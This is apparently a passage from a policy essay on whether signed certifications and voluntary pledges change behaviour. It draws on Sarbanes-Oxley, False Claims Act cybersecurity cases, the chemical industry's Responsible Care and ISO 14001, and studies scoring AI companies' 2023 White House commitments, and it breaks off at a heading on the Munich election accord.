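Section 906 is a criminal law. It requires the same two executives to attach a written statement to each report that contains financial statements, according to Justia's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021). They must certify that the report complies fully with securities law and fairly presents the company's condition and results in all material respects (those that would matter to an investor). An executive who certifies a report knowing that it falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the executive does so "willfully", though the Act doesn't explain the difference.

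The penalties for both signatures depend on what the signer knew. A chief executive who does not know that a subsidiary is inventing sales does not commit a crime by signing. That gives executives a reason not to ask questions, which is partly why section 302 makes them vouch for the controls that should alert them to problems.

### The sworn statements of 2002

The first of these signatures came slightly before the Act. In June 2002 the SEC ordered the top two executives of 947 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate, or to explain under oath why they could not. The deadline for 688 of the companies was 14 August. The SEC listed the certifications on its website as they arrived, and newspapers kept tallies. More than 95% of the 688 met the deadline, according to *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2003).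 The rest were all bankrupt or in well-publicised accounting trouble.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, looked for a reaction in share prices. If a share that normally moves in step with the market rises by 1.8% on the day the executives swear, while the market rises by 1%, the extra 0.8% is the "abnormal return", which may reflect the news that they swore. The researchers found no significant abnormal return for either the companies that certified or those that failed to. Haslem's explanation, in Yeager (2007), *FSU researcher*, was that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

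Other researchers who studied the same order disagree. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) reports positive abnormal returns, on average, for companies whose executives certified. Griffin and Lont's *Taking the Oath* concludes that the order changed how investors respond to financial reports, but Hirtle says that a later version found larger price swings around certification and no significant abnormal returns. If the result depends on which companies and days a researcher includes, the effect on the average company was probably small.

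The effect may have been larger for banks, whose loans are hard for outsiders to value. Hirtle estimated that certification raised the share prices of 40 banks by 0.85% to 1%. The gains were larger at banks with features that make them harder to value. However, certification-day gains were statistically significant only at banks that certified five or more days before the deadline. Hirtle suggests that the first few certifications settled investors' doubts about the rest. This is plausible, but all 40 banks certified within the same two weeks, so other news about banks could also have contributed.

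These studies measure only investors' trust around the time of the order. If executives had corrected their accounts because they were about to swear to them, share prices might not have reflected it. Prices would also have barely moved on the day if investors already expected nearly everyone to sign.

### Why nobody can isolate the signature

Researchers can test whether certification improved accounts by comparing companies that had to certify with similar ones that didn't. But only a few weeks passed before the SEC extended the requirement to all listed companies in late August 2002, which left little time to compare the two groups.

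The Act also created a regulator for auditors, stopped them selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, and required audit committees made up of independent directors. Section 404 made managers assess their company's internal controls each year and, at larger companies, made an outside auditor check them. (The 2026 White House accord on AI similarly combines controls, auditors and a board committee.) If accounts became more honest after 2002, the cause could be any of these changes, or the fright that Enron's collapse gave executives and auditors.

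*Harnessing CEO Overconfidence* (Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda, 2014) found that overconfident chief executives invested less and took fewer risks after the Act, and their companies performed better. These findings show a change in conduct, which share prices around a deadline can't show. But the paper attributes the change to more oversight and more varied opinions around the chief executive, and it studies the Act as a whole, so it doesn't isolate the effect of signing.

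Researchers can estimate the effect of the outside auditor's check of a company's controls by comparing small companies, which are exempt from it, with slightly larger ones. They can't estimate the signature's effect this way, because no listed company, large or small, has the audits and controls without the signature.

Voluntary certification is no easier to interpret. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) reports that companies whose executives chose to certify were less likely to inflate their earnings, and suggests that section 302 may therefore make the other companies more credible. I don't think this follows, because the volunteers may have been the companies that were already reporting honestly. Making every company sign doesn't give the others the volunteers' reasons for signing, and investors can no longer learn anything from who chose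 to sign.

Prosecutors have seldom used section 906. They charged Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, with false certification among other offences, but a jury acquitted him in 2005, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud. It is hard to prove what a chief executive knew, and a prosecutor who can prove it can usually bring an ordinary fraud charge as well, so section 906 adds little. The low number of cases could mean that the threat deters executives or that they have little to fear from it.

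### How a security score becomes a fraud case

Defence suppliers that handle sensitive information must meet a federal standard with 110 security requirements, such as controlling who can log in. Suppliers score themselves and report the result to the Department of Defense. A supplier starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

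MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 out of 110 in January 2021, implying that it was missing at most six requirements. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. The news site The Record reports that it was failing 78% of the requirements. MORSECORP corrected its score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. It admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million in 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

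The law behind the case is the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to deal with fraudulent suppliers in the Civil War. If a contract requires certain security measures and the supplier sends an invoice knowing that it hasn't taken them, the invoice can count as a false claim. Deliberately or recklessly ignoring the truth counts as knowing. The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay. A court can then award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Justice Department interprets the Act as applying even if no hacker has stolen anything.

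Most of these cases start with an insider. Under the Act, a private citizen can file a sealed complaint on the government's behalf and receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a law firm that represented the MORSECORP whistleblower. The government investigates and decides whether to take over the case. The MORSECORP whistleblower was the company's head of security, who alleged that senior executives knew of a "chronic failure" to comply, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ's Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*.

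The table gives five settlements.

| Company | Year | Paid | Who raised the problem | Whistleblower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 2025 | $4.6 million | Head of security | $851,000 |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | 2025 | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering | $1,512,000 |
| LOGZONE | 2026 | $507,144 | Government assessors | None reported |
| Honeywell Aerospace | 2026 | $2.04 million | Former employee | $375,823 |
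| ILC | 2026 | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity | $2.35 million |

Raytheon allegedly used a non-compliant computer system for work on 29 defence contracts, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. Starks (2026) reports in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* that ILC, which works for the Army and NASA, allegedly stored sensitive data with an outside cloud company without proper safeguards. Each whistleblower received about 18% of the settlement. Only MORSECORP admitted the facts, and the other four cases ended without a finding of liability.

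Cybersecurity settlements are small by the standards of the False Claims Act. McLean, in *Top DOJ False Claims Act Official Confirms Significant Upward Trajectory*, reports a Justice Department official's count of $52 million from nine such settlements in a year. That is less than 1% of the record $6.8 billion reported in the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The record needs some caution because six cases made up nearly 60% of it and defendants are appealing more than $2.8 billion in judgments, according to Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

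### The software form that the government stopped requiring

In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a company whose software many federal agencies used. The Biden administration responded by asking software producers to attest that they followed secure practices. All federal agencies had to obtain this attestation on a standard form before using certain outside software, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026).

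The form covered practices such as keeping software build systems separate and secure, and checking code for vulnerabilities. The chief executive could sign it or designate another employee with authority to bind the company. Some of the wording was soft. For example, the producer attested to a "good-faith effort" to address the security of code from other suppliers.

On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office ended the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". He also said that it had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored the threat from insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form, and their contracts may also require a list of a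 program's components.

It is fair to call the form "unproven", because nobody seems to have published a test of whether it made software safer. But the four-paragraph memo offers no evidence that the form failed, and the form had applied across the government for less than two years. The replacement, which lets each agency design its own checks, is also untested. Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) expects more uncertainty for companies that sell software to the government. SC Media's *The Trump administration’s recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* finds it odd that the memo still endorses the form it made optional. A supplier that signs the form falsely to win a contract could presumably still be sued for fraud.

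### Whether liability changes conduct or only the paperwork

The case for liability starts with the exam experiments, in which a warning of penalties cut cheating by about half and a promise alone had no clear effect. Some suppliers also seem to respond to penalties. Aero Turbine, a California contractor, reported its own violations and received credit for cooperating when it paid $1.75 million, according to the Justice Department's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. ILC's new owner says it learned of the problems after buying the company in June 2024 and had fixed them by October.

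However, MORSECORP overstated its score by 246 points while the Act was fully in force, and ILC's alleged failures lasted about six years. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with Honeywell Aerospace covers alleged violations from April 2020 to December 2023, including the period after the whistleblower sued in March 2022. The complaint was initially under seal, so the company may not have known about it for much of that period.

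The penalties may also be too low. Honeywell Aerospace paid about $2.4 million, including $350,000 towards the whistleblower's legal costs, for 45 months of alleged non-compliance. If only one such violation in ten is discovered, a company that cared only about money would expect to pay about $240,000, probably less than it costs a large company to meet the standard. That estimate excludes the company's own legal bills and the risk of losing future contracts. Honeywell's agreement also left the government free to pursue individuals, bring criminal charges or bar the company from federal work.

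The people who made the false statements may not be the ones who pay. Raytheon's alleged conduct ended in 2021, and Nightwing acquired the business in 2024. ILC's parent company also acquired the problem when it bought ILC. This gives buyers a good reason to check a target's security before a deal, but it does little to deter the manager who reports a score. Sarbanes-Oxley handles this better because the signer personally faces the penalty.

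None of these settlements can show how well liability deters, because they are all cases in which it failed. Suppose that fear of a lawsuit persuades 300 out of 1,000 suppliers to fix their networks, and nine others settle. The public record would contain only the nine. A better test would be for the government to assess a random sample of suppliers every year and compare the results with the scores they had reported. It already has assessors who can do this. They gave LOGZONE a score of −170, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. If the gap between reported and assessed scores narrowed after a run of well-publicised settlements, that would be decent evidence that liability works.

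The strongest reply to all this is Vought's argument that companies respond to liability by improving their documents. Executives can protect themselves without changing the underlying conduct. They can qualify what they sign with wording such as "to my knowledge" or "good-faith effort", or they can delegate. Before signing the accounts, a finance chief may ask 40 division heads to sign for their own figures. This can improve the accounts if it makes a division head look again and find an error. It also gives the finance chief 40 other people to blame, and each of the 40 may feel that somebody else is checking.

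But paperwork can make a lie provable. The government could compare MORSECORP's score of 104 with the consultant's −142 and show when the company had learned of the difference. If the company had said only that it took security seriously, there would have been much less to disprove. Companies that fear lawsuits will choose vaguer wording if they can, so it matters that the government wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications and the scoring rules for suppliers. The government also wrote the software form, which was weaker where it required only good faith.

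Somebody still has to know that the statement is false and be willing to report it. In four of the five settlements in the table, that person was an insider who stood to receive a share of the money. In fiscal 2025 whistleblowers filed 1,297 suits under the Act, and the government opened 401 investigations. More than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion recovered came from whistleblowers' suits, according to the Whistleblower Law Collaborative (2026). In January it also reported on a pending constitutional challenge to such suits in the US. If that challenge succeeds, suppliers will sign the same attestations, but far fewer people will be able to contest them.

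## Industry pledges outside AI: the chemical industry's Responsible Care

In the 1990s, the chief executives of about 180 American chemical companies signed a yearly statement about safety and pollution as part of a programme called Responsible Care. At first nobody outside the industry checked these statements, and no law backed them, whereas executives who lie when certifying company accounts can go to prison. Researchers have been able to test the programme unusually well because American factories must report their toxic emissions to the government whether or not their companies have signed.

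### What the chemical companies signed

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), cite polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful firm could not escape the blame on its own.

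The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s and made it a condition of membership. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, counts about seven American trade associations with environmental codes, out of thousands. Most of the seven represented industries, such as chemicals and oil, that sell mainly to other manufacturers. She suggests that the public sees these industries' accidents more readily than their benefits.

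Members pledged to follow ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and its chief executive signed the assessment, so the programme involved attestations as well as pledges. But the codes specified little about the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

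Enforcement was weak too. Nash reports that at first there was no deadline, and only a consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of December 1999 and began naming the slowest companies to a committee, which urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned, but the association says it has not expelled any. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law limits how far rivals can punish each other.

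### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox followed 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members of Responsible Care owned about a third of the plants. The emissions figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register that began in 1987, before the pledge existed.

They weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release that year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. Suppose a plant in Ohio releases 130 weighted units in a year when similar plants normally release 100. The next year it releases 110, and the norm is 90. Its excess has shrunk from 30 to 20, so it has improved relative to its peers as well as in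 absolute terms.

Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap of 0.045 a year was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, which was about 0.4. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, to remove any lasting differences between companies, the estimate was still negative but no longer significant. Its 95% confidence interval was about −0.15 to +0.01, so any benefit was probably very small. However, this second estimate is based only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the pledge did not speed up members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

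The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990 the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and by only about 2 among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, the pledge helped by pushing non-members to improve, but that improvement would make it look less effective when members are compared with non-members.

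In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to account better for the fact that companies choose whether to join, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local regulators force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company. If Dow joins as a result, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too, although nothing there has changed. Comparing plants that are in the programme for such outside reasons with similar plants outside it should show the effect of membership itself.

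Their published version, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, equal to about four years of the average plant's pollution reductions. This result depends heavily on the statistical adjustment. In the raw averages from their earlier draft, air pollution per worker fell faster at members' plants (11.8% a year) than at other plants (2.6%). The method also assumes that a cleaner process developed at a company's New Jersey plant does not spread to its Louisiana plant. This is a strong assumption, although they ran tests to check it.

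The same two economists found that membership reduced accidents. One method put the reduction at about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%, and another put it at 0.66 per 100 plants. A likely reason the programme did better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, while much of the harm from emissions falls on the neighbours. Members therefore had a selfish reason to use the safety advice that the association shared.

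### Why a weak pledge attracts poor performers

King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their size and line of business were more likely to be members. Large companies and those with well-known names were also more likely to belong. (To measure how well known a name was, they asked business students whether they recognised it.)

Heavy polluters have more to gain from the respectability of a pledge because they have more to fear from campaigners, lawsuits and inspectors. If nobody checks, they can sign without paying to clean up. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) includes this problem, known as adverse selection, among the main challenges for industry pledges. The table gives an invented example with three companies.

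| | Dirty company | Middling company | Clean company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the badge | $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| Cost of the paperwork | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of meeting the code | $2,000,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Gain from joining if nobody checks | $900,000 | $600,000 | $200,000 |
| Gain from joining if auditors check | −$1,100,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Without checks, all three companies join, the dirty one gains the most and nobody cleans up. With strict checks, the dirty company stays out and the middle one cleans up. Strict checks therefore make the badge more informative about all three companies but change the conduct of only one. A simple comparison of members with non-members would overstate the pledge's effect, because the two groups already differed before the pledge.

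A company may also make less effort once membership has eased the pressure on it. King and Lenox describe membership as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. They also describe it as a kind of insurance, because a member that has an accident can say it was following accepted practice.

Adverse selection does not fully explain Responsible Care, though. Many of the first members already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the programme, so they had not joined to gain the Responsible Care label. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies later rushed to join or that clean ones left to protect their reputations. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

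### What outside auditors added

The association announced a new system in 2002. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), one reason was that government rules by then covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so members were largely promising to obey the law. From 2005, members had to hire accredited outside auditors to inspect their headquarters and plants. The first audits were due by the end of 2007, and companies had to renew their certificates every three years. Auditors checked that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, but the standard set no limit on emissions.

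In Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says the industry resisted his findings at first, then brought in outside verification and a way to discipline companies that fell short. He thought these reforms were working, and cites research from 2005 in which members were more likely to have management systems that were reducing toxic waste. Certification started that year, so the research provides little evidence about the audits.

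Later studies that compared members with other chemical companies before and after the change found no benefit. The published version of the certification study, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and finds no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit. However, an auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing pollution without establishing that its pollution is falling.

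### ISO 14001, an audited standard

The usual example of an audited pledge that works is ISO 14001, an environmental standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) launched in 1996. A certified site must review its environmental practices, write an action plan, name the people responsible and have a way to fix problems. Companies can declare their own compliance, but ISO encourages outside audits, and certified sites are audited again every year. Setup and auditing cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. Like Responsible Care, the standard doesn't require any particular level of emissions.

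Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), studied 3,709 American sites with significant air pollution, of which 151 had certificates by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which government records listed a site as breaking clean air rules. Certified sites were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of 1.1 percentage points. After adjusting for the kinds of site that seek certification, they estimated that certification cut time in breach by 7.7 percentage points, which they describe as about 25 days a year.

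The adjustment therefore accounts for most of the estimated effect. It implies that the certified sites would have been in breach about 19% of the time without certification, well above average. This is plausible, because sites that received more inspections and had middling compliance records were the most likely to seek a certificate. But the main model assumes that a site's emissions affect its compliance only by affecting whether it gets certified. Potoski and Prakash say that their results do not depend on this assumption. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points, and they warn that some of the effect may come from other voluntary programmes that the same sites had joined.

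Potoski and Prakash think outside audits explain why ISO 14001 did better than Responsible Care, since managers and regulators told them that audits discouraged shirking. Selection could also explain some of the difference. The expense may put off companies that only want the certificate, and a site willing to pay for audits may have already decided to improve. The results are also hard to compare because the ISO 14001 study measured legal compliance and the Responsible Care study measured emissions. The evidence on whether ISO 14001 reduces emissions is mixed, and *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*, by Nemati, Zheng and Hu, lists several studies that found no effect.

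Responsible Care later added audits through a certification modelled on ISO 14001, and companies could get one certificate that covered both. The two later studies found no visible improvement after this change, which suggests that audits alone did not produce the ISO 14001 result.

Auditors may need someone with legal power behind them. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where operators set up their own safety institute. According to a study they cite, the institute greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if the law behind it were weaker.

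### Climate targets that disappeared

A company that sets its own target can also drop it before anyone checks. Finnair had an emissions target for 2020, but its financial statements that year did not mention it. The airline had instead set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Finnair was one of many. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Climate Change*, Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and her colleagues traced 1,041 companies with emissions targets due in 2020. The table uses counts from CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets*, with the first row calculated by subtraction.

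| What happened to the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Company reported meeting it | 633 | 60.8% |
| Company reported missing it | 88 | 8.5% |
| Target disappeared | 320 | 30.7% |

A target counted as having disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it or postponed it. Columbia News Service reports that the researchers looked more closely at 117 of the 320 companies whose targets disappeared, all of which had promised to cut their total emissions, and found that 63% would have missed their targets. If the same were true of all 320, about 290 of the 1,041 companies (28%) would have missed their targets, more than three times the number that admitted it. This is a rough estimate, because the 117 may not be typical of the rest.

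Some of the 633 successes were probably targets that companies already expected to meet, and the pandemic also reduced many companies' emissions in 2020.

Most companies faced no consequences for missing an emissions target, according to Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?*, while CarbonCopy reports that announcing a target improved their media coverage. A company that expects praise for announcing a target and no reaction to missing it has good reason to announce one, whether or not it intends to meet it.

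### How far AI developers resemble chemical companies

AI developers compete with one another but share a reputation, as the chemical companies did. A developer that spends an extra three months on safety tests gives its competitors three months to catch up, but a disaster at one company would probably bring public anger and new laws for all of them. Each developer therefore has a reason to want the others to take safety precautions while avoiding the delay itself.

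King and Lenox note that overfishing harms the fishermen themselves, whereas pollution harmed chemical companies mainly through public opinion. A trade association can therefore protect its members' shared reputation by changing public opinion without reducing pollution. AI developers have somewhat more at stake directly, since a model could damage its developer's own systems, which is more like a plant explosion than like emissions. If the accident results are a guide, pledges may do more to prevent that kind of harm than harm to outsiders.

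The biggest difference between the chemical industry and AI is in what outsiders can measure. The law required chemical plants to report their releases of each chemical in pounds. AI safety has no comparable register and no agreed unit of risk, so scores for AI companies rest mostly on what the companies publish. King and Lenox could also compare members with well over a thousand companies outside the programme, whereas few leading AI developers have refused to sign anything. Even with these advantages, studies of Responsible Care disagree about whether the pledge made things worse or just failed to improve them. King and Lenox warned that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible".

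## The 2023 White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the promises that 16 AI companies made to the Biden White House. Their study is the most thorough attempt to judge AI companies' pledges. They describe these promises as the first major commitments that leading AI companies made to a government.

### Who signed, and what they promised

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024.

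The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) contains eight commitments. In the two on safety, the companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons (a practice called red-teaming), and to share information about risks with each other and with governments. In the two on security, they promised to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report flaws.

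The other four are meant to earn public trust. The companies promised to help people recognise AI-made audio and images, for example with watermarks, and to publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests. They also promised to prioritise research on harms to society, such as bias. The last promise, to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, is close to what an AI company would want to do anyway.

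In July, the promises about particular models applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", a frontier that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any model only as capable as GPT-4. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covered models more powerful than the same company's best existing one. Suppose GPT-4 scores 80 on some measure of general ability and a smaller company's best model scores 60. If the smaller company releases a model that scores 75, the September wording covers it but the July wording does not.

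The September text was looser in other ways. Companies had to pay attention to particular dangers only "where relevant" to the model's abilities and use, and to share information only as far as their contracts allowed. It also said that companies with different roles in the industry have different responsibilities.

### From a promise to a score

Wang and colleagues based each of their 30 yes-or-no indicators on a passage from the commitments. They used only documents the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and backed each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117.

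Wang and colleagues call 75.6% agreement substantial. However, two people who each gave out about half the points at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

One indicator comes from the sentence "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", meaning the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The sentence does not define "empowering", so the researchers required that a company identify such a team and that its documents show the team had adequate resources or the authority to act on risks.

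Only Google and Inflection passed this indicator, while the other 14 companies, including OpenAI, scored 0. Google's and Inflection's documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams with the authority to use a full range of tools against malicious users. Each indicator is worth one-thirtieth of the total, so Google's score of 76.7% would have been 73.3% without this point. Google described a team with authority, but that doesn't show that the team has ever delayed a launch. Nor does OpenAI's 0 show that its team lacked power.

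### The results

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple was last with four indicators (13.3%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% in an earlier version.

The table gives the average for each commitment, taken from the earlier and longer version, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones.

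| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangers | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 4 | 55% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

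Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The published paper gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results, but the second figure can't be right. If none of the other five companies met all three indicators, they could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8%. The company scores in the earlier version add up to 8 points, or 17%.

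### What a zero can mean

The low score for model weights may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. Anthropic mentioned a programme for detecting insider threats, for example, and OpenAI and Microsoft described a secure research environment with access controls. This is a fair argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show what the companies that didn't disclose were doing.

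The score for rewarding outsiders was low, with eight companies scoring zero. A company that has published nothing about a reward scheme probably doesn't have one, because such a scheme works only if people know about it.

Points awarded for a commitment can also be misleading. In July 2024 Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's reward scheme excluded problems with its models, and that Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's schemes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Five months later, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for this commitment. Either OpenAI had changed its scheme or the criteria were generous. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who tracks the companies' safety work, told Transformer that most of them technically met most of the commitments but often carried them out weakly.

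The scores also can't reflect how well a company tested its models. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o into a single week, and a whistleblower's complaint that staff planned the launch party before they knew the model was safe. Such a report could not lower OpenAI's score, because Wang and colleagues excluded press coverage.

Some of the promises did not apply to the companies that made them. Fourteen companies got a full score for marking AI-made audio and images, but many of them do not make models that produce either. Such a company gained four points, or 13 percentage points, without doing anything. Some signatories build few or no models of their own, so they had few or no weights to protect, yet they lost three points for scoring zero on protecting weights. The researchers thus counted one irrelevant promise as kept and the other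 as broken. The two choices roughly cancel out in a company's total, but they exaggerate the gap between the best-kept commitment and the worst.

### Whether signing made a difference

The July signatories scored much higher than the September ones, which may be a selection effect. Wang and colleagues found an even larger gap between members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, and the other companies. The forum's six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

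These two comparisons are nearly the same, because all six Forum members signed in July. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, about the same as Adobe or Palantir. If signing early had raised scores by giving companies more time, Inflection should have benefited too. One company proves little, but its score fits the idea that large developers with established safety teams were always going to do better. Forum membership also earned points directly, since most companies credited with belonging to a group that shares information on risks were credited for the Forum, but this explains only a small part of the 34-point gap.

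Wang and colleagues also have no baseline from before the companies signed. When they used an AI search tool to find more evidence, they asked what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed. The sources they list include a 2022 article by Meta on AI and the climate and Scale AI's usage policy from the same year. A company could therefore earn a point for something it was already doing. Every company met the indicator for reporting what its models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives.

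A researcher could build a rough baseline by scoring documents from before July 2023 on the same 30 indicators, then comparing the change in signatories' scores with the change for developers that never signed, such as Samsung and Naver. This would still measure disclosure rather than conduct, and it would depend on web archives, since companies often remove old pages.

### The case for the commitments

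Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommend tailoring commitments to what each company does, and suggest that companies publish a report on each commitment six months after signing. The White House tailored its 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, giving Meta and Microsoft different duties to match the platforms they run.

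The researchers also found that companies judged their own compliance generously. Meta claimed that it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models that anyone could read. Salesforce claimed credit for a reward scheme that did not specify whether it covered AI systems. The researchers viewed Anthropic's page more favourably because it listed each of the company's voluntary commitments beside what it had done about them.

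The main argument for the commitments is speed. The White House met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 and had a finished text by July. Several people told Transformer the commitments were a good first step because they were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules. The first binding rules followed that October, when President Biden signed an executive order that, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), built on the commitments.

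Voluntary promises may also help companies settle on common practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in the same month that the first companies signed, and the second commitment was to "establish or join" a group of this kind. The Forum now publishes technical reports, partly to help its members meet voluntary commitments. Six of the eight signatories that make audio or image models sit on the steering committee of a coalition that sets standards for labelling where digital content came from. If the White House text prompted any of this, companies that never signed would benefit too, and comparing signatories with non-signatories would understate its effect. But the companies also had commercial reasons to agree on standards, and may have done so anyway.

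Both the administration and its critics thought voluntary promises were not enough. The July document calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, told Transformer that outside assessments would eventually need "teeth".

### The Munich accord on elections

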